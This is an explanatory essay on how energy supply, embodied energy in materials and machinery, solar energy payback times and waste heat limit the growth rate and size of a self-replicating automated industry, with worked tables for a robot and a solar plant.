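# Energy supply, energy payback time and waste heat as limits on the growth of self-replicating industry

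## How energy can limit an industry that builds copies of itself

A self-replicating industry is a set of machines, factories and power plants that together can make more of all of themselves from raw materials. The world economy already does this with human workers, whom an automated industry would not need. If such an industry puts its output into expansion, it grows exponentially, because the new factories help to build the next ones, and its doubling time stays the same as it grows. Building each copy takes energy, which the industry has to collect from sunlight, fuel or some other source. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, which has to escape to space. Energy can therefore limit both how fast the industry grows and how large it becomes.

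*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, describes self-replicating industry as closer to an ordinary economy than to a robot that builds another robot. Many kinds of machine in many factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. A smelter turns ore into metal, a machine shop cuts the metal into gears and shafts, robots assemble these into cranes and trucks, and some of the cranes and trucks help build the next smelter. Only the whole set of machines and factories can copy itself, and if it cannot make a part it needs, such as bearings, it stops growing when that part runs out.

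Such an industry must make thousands of different items, and tonnes of steel cannot be added to numbers of microchips without a common unit. Energy is a better unit here than money, which economists usually use. Prices would collapse once machines made everything, including more machines, so Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, measures physical output instead in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Every physical process uses energy, the joules used in smelting can be added to those used in haulage, and the total for a finished object, its embodied energy, is in the same unit as a power plant's output. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, suggest dividing the energy needed to make one copy by the copy's mass. For the bacterium *E. coli* this gives about 48 megajoules per kilogram (a megajoule,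 MJ, is a million joules), since a cell burns roughly three times its own weight in glucose to make another cell. A steelworks can be measured the same way. The measure does not reflect difficulty, because a joule used in a chip factory counts the same as one used in a cement kiln, although the chip factory is far harder to build.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could build a copy of itself from a stock of parts, but according to the historical survey *From Idea to Reality*, his work did not address fuel or energy. *Artificial Living Plants* (Moore, 1956) proposed seashore machines that would run on sunlight, build copies of themselves from air, water and sand, and yield useful materials to whoever harvested them. In a 1970 lecture quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the physicist Freeman Dyson described a desert machine that would turn rock and sunlight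 into electricity, and whose descendants could supply a hundred times the power output of the United States. A 1980 NASA study planned a self-copying factory for the Moon, and in 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt sketched a desert colony of solar cells and small robots that, in Freitas and Merkle's summary, would double every three to six months. Interest in self-copying industry returned in 2025 and 2026 because of AI. The supply of workers has always limited industrial growth because, as Binder writes, "you cannot manufacture new workers". If robots under AI control could do the work, growth would depend on how fast machines can make machines, and both Forethought and Binder estimate a doubling time of about a year with present technology.

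### Energy, power and growth

Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used. One watt is one joule per second, so a robot that draws 1 kilowatt uses 86 MJ in a day. Dividing the energy needed to build a machine by the power available gives the time it takes to supply that energy. The fourth part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 MJ to make from raw materials and produces 10 MJ a day. The panel needs ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it, a period engineers call the energy payback time. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than this payback time allows, even if nothing else limits its growth.

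The growth rate is the fraction by which an industry grows per unit of time, assuming each new piece starts contributing at once. The doubling time equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. An industry that grows at 1% a day doubles in 69 days. Compounding matters more at high rates. An industry with a growth rate of 0.8 per year is about 2.2 times as large after a year, rather than 80% larger, and doubles in about ten months.

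Energy can also be counted either as primary energy, which is the fuel or heat a power station uses, or as the electricity delivered to the user. A station that turns 40% of its heat into electricity burns 100 MJ of fuel to deliver 40 MJ, so a component that took 40 MJ of electricity to make can appear in a table as either 40 or 100. Binder points out that tables of embodied energy normally use the primary figure. For an industry that runs on electricity alone, dividing that figure by a solar panel's electrical output without converting it first gives a payback time 2.5 times too long at 40% efficiency.

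### Limits on speed and limits on size

Moore's 1956 article already contains both kinds of limit. He proposed judging any design by how long a population of the machines would take to double. He thought machines that doubled in six months or a year would be very successful, while a machine that doubled only as fast as money at compound interest would be a poor investment. The energy needed to build a machine rises with its mass, and so roughly with the cube of its length, but the sunlight it catches rises only with its area, the square of its length. A machine made twice as long in every direction takes eight times as much energy to build and collects four times as much power, so it needs twice as long to collect the energy for a copy. Moore concluded that the machines should be small, or at least very thin. Algae on a pond double in less than a week, while a sequoia may take centuries.

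The energy needed per copy, divided by the power available to make copies, limits how fast the industry can grow. Moore also warned about its size. With a reproduction time of one year, a single machine would have more than a billion descendants after thirty years, and these would soon fill the oceans and continents and block one another's sunlight. The sunlight that falls on a planet, the area on which machines can collect it and the heat that the planet can radiate away all limit the industry's size by capping its total power.

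A toy colony shows that we can infer little about one kind of limit from the other. Suppose that one unit of the colony takes 20,000 MJ to build, covers 100 square metres of desert and delivers 200 MJ a day, all of which goes into building more units. Nothing wears out, and each new unit starts work immediately. The growth rate is 200 divided by 20,000, or 1% a day. The colony begins with one unit and has 100 square kilometres to fill, which is room for a million units. In each of the other two rows of the table, one number is different.

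| Colony | Energy per unit | Land | Doubling time | Power when the land is full | Time to fill the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20,000 MJ | 100 km² | 69 days | 2.3 gigawatts | 3.8 years |
| Cheaper units | 10,000 MJ | 100 km² | 35 days | 2.3 gigawatts | 1.9 years |
| More land | 20,000 MJ | 1,000,000 km² | 69 days | 23 terawatts | 6.3 years |

Halving the energy needed to build each unit doubles the colony's growth rate without changing its final power. With ten thousand times as much land, the colony grows at the same rate but reaches ten thousand times the final power. The time to fill the land, shown in the last column, depends on both limits, but only weakly on the amount of land. Filling ten thousand times as much land takes only two and a half more years, because it requires about thirteen more doublings.

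The time an industry takes to reach an energy limit depends on its doubling time as well as the size of the limit. Binder considers a solar build-out from the world's present 18 terawatts to 6,000 terawatts, which would take panels on all the land on Earth. That is a little over eight doublings, which would take more than eight years at one doubling a year, but less than three months at ten days per doubling. Ten days is about the shortest doubling time Binder finds for a solar supply designed for fast copying. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that the production of computer chips could grow by about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) on energy collected on Earth, and by about nine more with solar collectors in space. We can't infer from these figures alone how long that growth would take.

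Crowding is one reason the separation is not perfect. In the toy colony, every new unit finds free land. But if units cannot move, those in the middle are soon surrounded, and only those at the edge can still place copies. According to an analysis that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, exponential growth on the surface of a planet then lasts only a few generations, after which the number of units rises with the square of the number of generations. To avoid this, Moore proposed giving the machines wheels or a propeller. But transport takes energy and time, so a colony that spreads over a continent may slow down well before the continent is full.

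If an industry learns to copy itself faster with every doubling, it can reach a higher growth rate on a larger planet, which has room for more doublings. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Its back-of-the-envelope extrapolation gives doubling times of less than a day before the Earth runs out of room for robots. Experience curves have no built-in lower limit, so calculating the minimum energy needed to build a copy is one way to check how far such a curve can continue.

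Waste heat limits the size of the industry, because the Earth can radiate only so much heat without warming too much. It also limits how fast the industry can grow, because a machine that works too hard to finish a copy sooner will produce more heat than it can shed and be damaged.

### What an energy limit can establish

If labour, design and raw materials do not limit growth, how quickly can the industry double within the limits set by energy, and how much total power can it reach?

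The answer is an upper limit on growth, because a real industry also needs everything that the question leaves out. Binder shows this for a whole economy with a table in which each entry gives the amount of one sector's output needed to expand another sector by one unit, such as electricity per unit of steelmaking capacity or steel per unit of generating capacity. The table as a whole determines the fastest possible growth rate. No entry is negative, so if an analyst replaces unknown entries with zero, the table describes an economy that needs less in order to grow, and the calculated rate is equal to or higher than the true one. An analyst can therefore keep only the entry for the energy needed to build energy supply, set the others to zero, and still get a valid upper limit.

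A real industry would grow more slowly than the energy limit allows. In Binder's model of an automated American economy with current technology, the fastest growth rate is 1.15 per year, a doubling time of about seven months. Making all energy free raises the rate only to about 1.5 per year, or a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Faster energy supply is therefore necessary for very fast growth but not sufficient. People may also want to consume some of the output. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half of its output would double every 20 months, compared with roughly one year under full reinvestment. Governments may also forbid self-replicating industry altogether. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial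 explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, and it applies even more to a calculation that considers only energy.

Any such ceiling applies only to a given technology and only to an industry that supplies its own energy. A limit calculated for today's silicon panels does not apply to panels that use a tenth of the material. Only a limit based on the thermodynamic minimum energy for turning a given ore into a given metal holds however much designs improve. A small colony connected to an existing power grid can grow faster than its own panels would permit until its demand is no longer small compared with the grid's capacity.

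## The energy needed to make a kilogram of machinery

The energy an industry needs to make one more copy of a machine is the machine's mass multiplied by its embodied energy in megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg). The figure per kilogram depends on the system boundary, which sets what energy the analyst counts. One analyst may count the energy used from the mine to the finished part, while another counts only the energy used from the smelter gate to the ingot.

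### What the figure counts

Aluminium shows how much the boundary matters. Refineries extract alumina (aluminium oxide) from bauxite ore. Smelters then dissolve the alumina in a molten salt and pass a current through it between carbon electrodes, and liquid metal collects at the bottom. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2017) gives the average energy that American plants used for each step in 2010. Converted to megajoules per kilogram of metal, the data give these totals:

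| What the analyst counts | MJ per kg of aluminium |
|---|---|
| Electrolysis alone | 54 |
| Electrolysis, alumina, carbon anodes and casting | 77 |
| The same, plus hot and cold rolling into sheet | 85 |
| Ingot made from ore, in primary energy | 195 |
| Ingot made from scrap | 6.5 |

The figure rises from 77 to 195 MJ/kg when it includes the energy lost in generating electricity. The study assumes that the American grid used about 3.1 units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity it delivered, and most of the energy used to make aluminium is electricity. Both figures are correct, but 77 MJ/kg is closer to what an industry running on its own solar panels would have to supply.

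Published statistics also differ in which steps they count. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* covers only the electricity that smelters use, excluding casting and the plants that make the carbon electrodes, and the institute warns against using the data for life cycle assessment. *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025) compares the main producing countries and adds the energy used to make imported alumina to the figures of the countries that buy it. Otherwise, a country could appear efficient simply by importing its alumina. The report leaves out bauxite mining.

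Estimates also differ in whether they count the energy in raw materials that could be burned as fuel. Making a kilogram of aluminium consumes about 0.43 kg of carbon anode, which would release about 14 MJ if burned. The Department of Energy excludes this "feedstock energy" from its figure of 77 MJ/kg, and including it would raise the figure to about 91 MJ/kg. The choice matters even more for plastics, because burning a kilogram of polyethylene releases over 40 MJ.

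None of these figures includes the energy needed to build the smelter. Analysts can ignore that energy for a plant that runs for decades, because it is spread over so much metal, but they can't ignore it for an industry that doubles within months. Excluding the energy needed to build factories, the most useful boundary for a self-replicating industry runs from ore in the ground to a machine ready for work, with energy counted in the form the industry's own power plants deliver.

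### Current values for common materials

Most heavy machines consist largely of steel. Steelmakers used an average of 20.95 MJ/kg in 2024, according to *Energy use in the steel industry* by worldsteel, their trade association. That average includes steel made from scrap. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel* puts the blast-furnace route, which starts from ore, at about 24.2 MJ/kg. This excludes mining, preparing and transporting the raw materials, which make up roughly a tenth of the route's total energy use. Including them would bring the figure to about 27 MJ/kg. Binder uses 13 MJ/kg for carbon steel in calculations for an industry that runs on electricity.

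| Material | Energy in current practice (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic floor (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | about 5 | low |
| Glass | about 15 | close to zero |
| Steel | 21 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Aluminium | 77 | 29 |
| Solar-grade silicon | 200–300 | 30 |
| Microchips | thousands to tens of thousands | tens at most |

The current values for copper and polyethylene come from Binder. Those for cement, glass, silicon and microchips are round numbers that give only the order of magnitude. The aluminium figure agrees reasonably well with other estimates. The World Economic Forum gives about 70 MJ/kg, and *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) assumes 80 MJ/kg for a rudimentary smelter in a space colony.

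Silicon and chips take so much energy to make because the silicon must be very pure and the chips must be made precisely. Sand is easy to dig up, and removing its oxygen is no harder than removing alumina's, but a solar cell needs silicon with almost no foreign atoms, and most of the energy goes into removing them. A chip's circuits occupy only the top few micrometres of a silicon wafer, but making them takes hundreds of steps in filtered air, with pumps and furnaces running throughout. The energy used therefore depends on the wafer's area and the number of steps much more than on the chip's weight.

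### The thermodynamic floor

The last column of the table gives the thermodynamic floor, the least energy that the laws of physics allow for turning given raw materials into a given product. Chemists calculate it from the Gibbs free energy, which measures how much work a chemical change can deliver or must receive at constant temperature and pressure. Splitting one mole of hematite, the most common iron ore, into iron and oxygen takes at least 742 kilojoules and yields 112 grams of iron, which works out to 6.6 MJ/kg. Splitting one mole of alumina takes at least 1,582 kilojoules and yields only 54 grams of aluminium, which works out to 29 MJ/kg. Aluminium has the higher floor because it binds oxygen more tightly and because its atoms are lighter, so a kilogram contains more of them.

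The theoretical minimum energy depends only on the starting materials and the product, so a better process can't lower it unless it uses different starting materials. The U.S. Department of Energy calculates a minimum of about 23 MJ/kg for aluminium because it assumes a carbon anode, which burns up during smelting and supplies part of the energy. Changing a metal's shape takes almost no energy in theory, but American mills use nearly 8 MJ/kg to roll aluminium into sheet, over a hundred times the theoretical minimum.

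Binder puts the best current practice for both iron and aluminium within a factor of about two of the floor. The Department's data support this for aluminium. American plants averaged 77 MJ/kg in 2010, and the best existing technology would need about 57, almost twice the floor of 29. Technologies still under development might lower this to 35, although the Department calls that estimate speculative. Most of the energy used above the floor is lost as heat. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance*, a review of smelter physics, puts the heat loss at half of the energy that goes into smelting.

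A factor of two looks optimistic for steel from blast furnaces. The world average of 21 MJ/kg is about 3.2 times the floor, even though that average includes steel made from scrap. *How resource-efficient is the global steel industry?* measures efficiency in exergy, the part of energy that can do useful work, and finds that ore-based production is 29.1% efficient, which implies an input more than three times the ideal. It estimates that moving ore-based production to the best available operation would cut the industry's total exergy input by 26%, whereas Use Less Group's *Steel Efficiency Analysis* sees less room for improvement, putting the average plant within little more than 10% of best practice. On either estimate, today's blast furnaces remain well over twice the floor, and Binder's 13 MJ/kg is better read as a figure for electrified steelmaking.

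Progress has slowed as well. Steelmakers used about 50 MJ/kg in the 1960s and have since cut that by 58%, but worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators 2025* (2025) reports 21.0, 21.3 and 20.95 MJ/kg for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and building that equipment takes energy. An industry trying to double quickly might do better with a simple furnace that wastes some heat.

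The chemical reactions that free copper from its ore account for little of the energy needed to make the metal. Miners process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of copper, and crushing that rock to powder takes far more energy.

The floor for copper is negative, which means that producing it could in principle release more energy than it uses. Much of the world's copper comes from sulphide ores, in which the metal is bound to sulphur. When the sulphur reacts with oxygen and water to form sulphuric acid, the reaction releases more energy than is needed to free the copper. Of the 123 materials for which Binder compares embodied energy with the floor, 11 have negative floors.

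Despite these negative values, production still takes energy. Copper takes 37 MJ/kg in practice, nearly twice as much as steel. Sulphide ore has to be mined and milled before any reaction can start. Much of the energy the reaction releases is heat, which a smelter can use to melt the next batch but can't use to drive the mill without turbines and generators. The U.S. Department of Energy also notes that a reaction with a negative minimum may still not happen unless a manufacturing process forces it.

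### The energy in one machine

Discussions of self-replicating industry often use a rough figure of 100 MJ/kg for finished machinery. We can test it by adding up the energy needed to make one machine, a one-tonne, cable-powered industrial robot. We assume a parts list similar to that of a heavy factory robot, with a steel frame, some aluminium in the arm, copper in the motors and a cabinet of electronics.

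The calculation allows 10 MJ/kg for shaping metal parts, slightly more than rolling or extruding aluminium takes, to allow for forging and machining. It also assumes that a quarter of the metal ends up as shavings and offcuts, so 950 kg of parts requires 1,267 kg of metal. The figure for electronics, 1,000 MJ/kg, would fit circuit boards with a twentieth of their mass in microchips, if the microchips took 20,000 MJ/kg to make. Assembly and testing use an average of 5 kilowatts for 100 hours. Transport adds 0.3 MJ/kg, enough for about 1,000 km by rail.

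| Item | Mass (kg) | MJ/kg | Energy (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and cast iron | 780 | 21 | 16,380 |
| Aluminium | 120 | 77 | 9,240 |
| Copper | 50 | 37 | 1,850 |
| Plastics and rubber | 45 | 28 | 1,260 |
| Electronics | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Metal lost as offcuts | 317 | 29 | 9,160 |
| Shaping of metal parts | 950 | 10 | 9,500 |
| Assembly and testing | | | 1,800 |
| Transport | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 |
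| **Finished robot** | **1,000** | **54** | **54,490** |

Making the robot takes about 54 MJ/kg, roughly half of the rule of thumb. The raw materials and electronics account for 34 MJ/kg, and turning them into a robot adds another 20. Aluminium makes up 12% of the mass but takes more than half as much energy as all the steel.

Counting primary energy closes most of the gap. With aluminium at 195 MJ/kg, including the share lost as offcuts, the total rises to 73 MJ/kg. If shaping and assembly run entirely on electricity, and we convert that electricity to fuel at the American ratio of 3.1, the total reaches 97 MJ/kg. For a machine of this kind, 100 MJ/kg is a fair estimate of the primary energy but nearly double the delivered energy.

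The energy needed per kilogram varies by at least a factor of two, depending on the kind of machine. A crude excavator made entirely of steel, with the same allowances for shaping, offcuts, assembly and transport, would take about 40 MJ/kg. The robot's total would rise from 54 to about 98 MJ/kg if electronics replaced some of its steel and made up 5% of its mass instead of 0.5%. The least certain part of the estimate is the energy needed to make chips.

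Adding up the thermodynamic minimum for each material in the same list of parts, and counting copper, shaping and assembly as zero, gives a floor of about 10 MJ/kg for the whole robot. In principle, the energy needed could therefore fall by a factor of five or six. Roughly 20 of the current 54 MJ/kg go into shaping, offcuts, assembly and transport, which have almost no thermodynamic minimum and may be easier to reduce than the energy used in smelting. For steel, the Use Less Group similarly sees more to gain from wasting less metal during manufacturing than from improving the furnaces.

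### What could lower the figure

Recycling metal saves the most energy per kilogram, because the metal doesn't have to be separated from oxygen again. Melting and casting aluminium scrap takes about 6.5 MJ/kg in American plants, 8% of the energy needed for new metal. The World Economic Forum puts the share at 5%, which is close to the Department of Energy's figure for the best existing technology. Using recycled aluminium would cut the energy needed to make the robot from 54 MJ/kg to about 43. Scrap also saves energy in steelmaking, although most of the industry's scrap has to come from discarded products.

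That is a problem for an industry that grows exponentially, because its scrap comes from machines built one lifetime ago, when it was much smaller. If the industry doubles every year and its machines last ten years, the machines it scraps today amount to 1/1,024 of what it is building, since ten doublings have passed. Even if machines lasted only one year, scrap could supply at most half of the new metal. Today's economy has a milder version of this problem. MIT News reports that a team including the engineer Timothy Gutowski found that fast-growing developing countries lack enough recyclable material. A new industry could start by melting down old cars and buildings, but that stock doesn't grow with it. The factory can, however, remelt its offcuts at once, which would save much of the 9,160 MJ in the table.

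Direct electrification would also help by avoiding the losses of power stations. It could also reduce the energy needed to make steel, because electricity or hydrogen can replace the coal that steelmakers now use to remove oxygen and supply heat. With new aluminium and Binder's figure of 13 MJ/kg for steel, the robot would need about 46 MJ/kg.

Lighter design reduces the energy per machine, but it can raise the energy per kilogram. An aluminium part takes less energy than the steel part it replaces only if it weighs less than 27% as much (21 divided by 77), which is rarely possible. Thinner steel, hollow beams and fewer spare parts save energy more reliably. An industry that expects to replace its machines within a year or two could also leave out material needed only to make them last for decades.

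Today's industry seems able to make only moderate energy savings. The MIT group concluded that manufacturing as a whole could cut its energy use by only about half, partly because of the thermodynamic limits of the materials. An automated industry might save more, because it could choose its products more freely than a market economy, but the MIT estimate is still a reason for caution about any calculation that assumes savings of 90%.

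### What could raise the figure

Poorer ores raise the energy needed to produce a metal because more rock must be crushed for each kilogram. The crushing energy per kilogram of metal equals the energy to crush a kilogram of rock divided by the fraction of metal in it. If crushing and grinding take 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock, or 0.072 MJ/kg, then rock containing 0.5% copper requires 14 MJ per kilogram of copper. At 0.25% copper the figure is 29 MJ, and at 0.1% it is 72 MJ, about twice the total energy now needed to produce a kilogram of copper. Iron and aluminium are much less sensitive to this effect because their ores contain tens of per cent of metal.

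An industry that keeps doubling would quickly work through the best deposits, since each doubling uses about as much ore as all the earlier ones combined. *Energy limitations on materials availability* argues that the energy needed for extraction, though frequently overlooked, often determines the supply of a material. It also points out that producers can't rapidly expand the output of metals obtained only as by-products of others. Indium, which is used in transparent electrodes, comes mostly from zinc ores. An industry that wanted ten times as much indium and had no use for the extra zinc would have to count all the energy used in the additional mining toward the indium.

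Better machines may also need materials that take more energy to make. Gutowski notes that manufacturers are, on the whole, replacing less energy-intensive materials with more energy-intensive ones. Binder uses 45 MJ/kg for the amorphous iron in a transformer core, more than three times his figure for ordinary steel, although both are mostly iron. Adding sensors and processors would further raise the energy needed per kilogram of machinery. But a robot with better electronics might do the work of several crude ones, in which case the industry would still need less energy for the same output.

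### Do organisms grow fast because their food is ready-made?

Machinery seems slow to replicate compared with bacteria, which can double in twenty minutes. One explanation is that organisms start from processed material. An animal or a gut bacterium takes in sugars and amino acids that other organisms have made, as if a robot factory found finished gears and motors lying on the ground. Some estimates that assume such inputs put the energy needed to make living tissue at only about 1 MJ/kg.

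That is far too low for bacteria. *E. coli* takes about 48 MJ/kg according to Freitas and Merkle, nearly the same as the robot above. Ready-made food helps the cell in another way, because glucose supplies energy as well as material. Plants have already collected that energy from sunlight, so the cell doesn't need its own equipment to do so. Machines that used scrap metal and stored fuel would have a similar advantage until the stock ran out.

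This explanation fits algae less well, because they don't need ready-made food. They use sunlight to build themselves from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts, yet the fastest double every couple of hours in good conditions. Duckweed, a small floating plant that also makes its own food, takes between one and five days. But both take in their raw materials as gases or in solution, so they don't have to crush or melt rock. A kilogram of fresh algae also contains only about 4 MJ of chemical energy, because about four-fifths of it is water, which the cells take in as it is.

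Feedstock therefore partly explains why living things grow so fast, and easy access to dissolved material probably matters more than access to food made by other organisms. The comparison between *E. coli* and the robot also shows that energy per kilogram can't be the whole explanation. To take in 48 MJ/kg in twenty minutes, a bacterium needs about 40 kilowatts per kilogram of its own mass, while industrial machines typically handle a few watts per kilogram.

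## Energy payback times of today's power plants

The energy payback time of a power plant, the time it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it, also depends on the energy needed to run the plant:

payback time = energy to build the plant ÷ (yearly output − yearly energy for running it)

If a plant takes 5,000 MJ to build, produces 5,200 MJ a year and uses 200 MJ a year for maintenance, its payback time is one year. Analysts who assess a plant's whole life also add the energy for dismantling it to the energy for building it. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (Smith, Sekar and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), includes both. For a fast-growing industry, the dismantling energy hardly matters, because it is needed only decades after the plant has helped to build others.

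### Energy return, money and carbon

Engineers also compare plants by their energy return on investment, which is the energy a plant produces over its life divided by the energy invested in it. If running the plant takes little energy, this ratio is roughly its lifetime divided by its payback time. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2025), a compilation by the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, describes a solar plant in Sicily that pays back its energy in about a year. If it lasts 20 years, it returns about 20 times the energy invested.

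Two plants with the same energy return can have very different payback times. A plant with a payback time of one year and a life of 30 years has an energy return of 30, and so does a plant with a payback time of two years and a life of 60. But the first produces enough energy to build a copy of itself in one year, while the second takes two. A panel that lasted only a year and had a payback time of 12 days would also have an energy return of 30, and an industry built on such panels could grow about thirty times as fast as one built on the 30-year plants.

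Growth depends on the payback time because the energy a plant will produce in its twentieth year can't help build anything now. Making plants more durable can therefore slow growth. Suppose engineers double the life of the 30-year plant by putting 50% more energy into thicker glass and steel. Its energy return rises from 30 to 40, but its payback time lengthens from 12 months to 18.

Financial payback is the time a plant takes to earn back its price. The price includes wages, land, interest and profit, so it can change greatly while the energy needed to build the plant stays the same.

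Carbon payback time is how long a plant takes to avoid as much carbon dioxide as its manufacture released, and it depends mostly on the power stations that the plant displaces. In NREL's *Energy and Carbon Payback Times for Modern U.S. Utility Photovoltaic Systems*, a solar plant in Seattle has an energy payback time of 1.2 years but a carbon payback time of 20 years, because the local grid already emits little. For a plant in Phoenix, the times are 0.5 and 0.8 years. A new industry that runs only on its own panels displaces no older power stations, so only the energy payback time is relevant to its growth.

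### Building one kilowatt of solar power

The energy used to build a solar plant can be added up in the same way as for a robot. Manufacturers rate panels by their output in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre. Silicon panels had an average efficiency of 22% in late 2024, according to Fraunhofer ISE, so one kilowatt of rated power takes about 4.5 square metres of panels. At 11.6 kg per square metre, these weigh 53 kg, including 36 kg of glass and 7 kg for the aluminium frame.

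The silicon weighs little but goes through many processing steps. A furnace turns quartz into crude silicon, and a chemical plant purifies this into polysilicon. Another furnace melts the polysilicon, and a machine slowly pulls a single crystal from the melt. Wire saws cut the crystal into wafers about 0.14 mm thick, and a cell factory adds the layers and contacts that let the wafer deliver a current. One kilowatt of panels takes about 2.1 kg of polysilicon, but only 1.4 kg ends up in the panels, since much of the rest becomes sawdust.

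The table uses the energies per kilogram from the previous section, with 250 MJ/kg for polysilicon. The figures for wafers, cells and assembly are round estimates, as are the masses of steel and electrical equipment. The table counts each megajoule of fuel as one megajoule of electricity, as if electric furnaces and vehicles had replaced those that burn fuel.

| Item | Mass per kW (kg) | MJ/kg | Energy (MJ) |
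|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2.1 | 250 | 530 |
| Crystals and wafers | | | 300 |
| Cells | | | 200 |
| Glass | 36 | 15 | 530 |
| Aluminium frame | 6.7 | 85 | 570 |
| Plastics and copper | 7.7 | 29 | 220 |
| Panel assembly | | | 50 |
| Steel mounting with trackers | 40 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Inverter, transformer and cables | 8 | 60 | 480 |
| Foundations, transport and installation | | | 160 |
| **Total** | | | **4,040** |

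About half of the energy used to build a solar plant goes into the glass, aluminium and mounting steel that support the cells and protect them from the weather. A quarter goes into the silicon, from purification to finished cell.

The yearly output depends on the site. Suppose that panels that turn to follow the sun receive 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of sunlight per square metre a year at a sunny desert site and half as much at a cloudy northern one. Heat, dirt and wiring reduce the output to about 80% of what the rating implies. One kilowatt of panels delivers 2,000 kWh (7,200 MJ) a year in the desert and 1,000 kWh (3,600 MJ) in the north. Dividing 4,040 MJ by these figures gives a payback time of 0.56 years (205 days) at the sunny site and 1.1 years (410 days) at the cloudy one.

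### Batteries and a grid connection

These payback times apply to power at the edge of the solar field while the sun shines. Smelters and chip factories run day and night and may be far from the panels.

In the desert, one kilowatt of panels delivers about 5.5 kWh on an average day. If factories draw power evenly around the clock, about 60% of this has to pass through a battery with a capacity of about 3.5 kWh. Estimates of the energy needed to make lithium-ion batteries vary widely. At 600 MJ per kWh of capacity, this battery takes 2,100 MJ to make, half as much as the whole solar plant. A 100 km power line with its transformers might add 300 MJ, bringing the total for the plant, battery and line to 6,440 MJ. Losses in the battery and the line cut the yearly output by about 10%, to 6,480 MJ. The payback time therefore rises from 0.56 years to about one year.

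The battery is the main uncertainty. If making it took 300 MJ per kWh of capacity, the payback time would be 0.8 years, and at 1,200 MJ per kWh it would be 1.3 years. Batteries wear out sooner than panels, which lowers the energy return but doesn't change the payback time.

At the cloudy site a battery half the size is enough for an average day, and the same calculation gives 1.7 years. That is optimistic, because a battery that stores half a day's output can't store summer energy for winter. An industry there would have to build extra panels for the dark months or slow its factories. In either climate, it could do without most of the battery by running only in daylight, but it would then need more factories for the same production.

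### Published values

Recent estimates of the energy payback time of silicon solar plants mostly fall between 0.5 and 1.5 years. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* gives 0.9 years for systems made in Europe and installed in southern Europe, and 1.1 years for those installed in northern Europe. For rooftop systems made in China, the range is 1.0 to 1.3 years. The report's July 2026 edition (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the payback time at about one year, depending on location.

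Many of the calculations behind these figures are a few years old. The comparisons between countries assume panels with 19.9% efficiency, but the average is now 22%. If a square metre of panel still takes the same energy to make, the higher efficiency shortens the payback time by about a tenth.

Smith and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt solar plant with trackers, large central inverters and panels of 20.3% efficiency. They used recent inventories of materials and energy, and measured a new inverter themselves because the published inverter data dated from before 2005. The energy payback time ranged from 0.5 years in Phoenix to 1.2 years in Seattle, and was 0.6 years for the benchmark plant in Kansas. These results are lower than those from Task 12, the group in the International Energy Agency's solar programme that writes the usual rules for such studies. NREL cites a 2021 Task 12 assessment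 as an example of a payback time longer than a year.

The half-year and one-year estimates differ partly because panels on trackers collect more sunlight than panels fixed to a roof, and partly because the calculations differ. Panels lose about 0.7% of their output each year, and analysts usually divide the energy invested in a plant by its average annual output over its life. Smith and colleagues instead find the date when the plant's cumulative output exceeds the energy invested. When the payback time is under a year, their method uses only the output of new panels, which is about 10% above the thirty-year average. Estimates for an industry that doubles every year or two should also use the output of new panels, since most of its panels are always new.

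Payback times for solar panels used to be longer. *Energy Payback* (1999), from NLR (then called NREL), gives one to four years. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Bhandari and colleagues adjusted earlier results to the same sunlight and found averages from 1.0 year for cadmium telluride, a thin-film material that needs no purified silicon, to 4.1 years for single-crystal silicon. Manufacturers have since made wafers thinner and cells more efficient, and according to Fraunhofer ISE the silicon needed per watt fell from 16 grams in 2004 to about 2 grams in 2024. The institute also calculates that payback times fell by 12.8% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, cumulative production would have to double five more times, to 32 times today's total, to halve the payback time again, so experience with the present kind of panel is a slow way to achieve much faster growth.

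### Why the published figures look too short

Published payback times are calculated in terms of primary energy. Analysts convert the electricity from a solar plant into the fuel that the local grid would have used to generate it. With a grid efficiency of 35%, the value Fraunhofer ISE uses to compare studies, each megajoule of solar electricity counts as 2.9 MJ of fuel. This conversion makes sense for a country that wants to know how much fuel its solar plants will save.

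A solar panel has a shorter energy payback time if the grid around it is inefficient. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports Fraunhofer values for the same Chinese-made panel of 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada. Sunlight explains only part of the difference. Canada gets most of its electricity from hydropower, which counts as far more efficient than burning coal, so each kilowatt-hour from a panel there counts as saving less energy.

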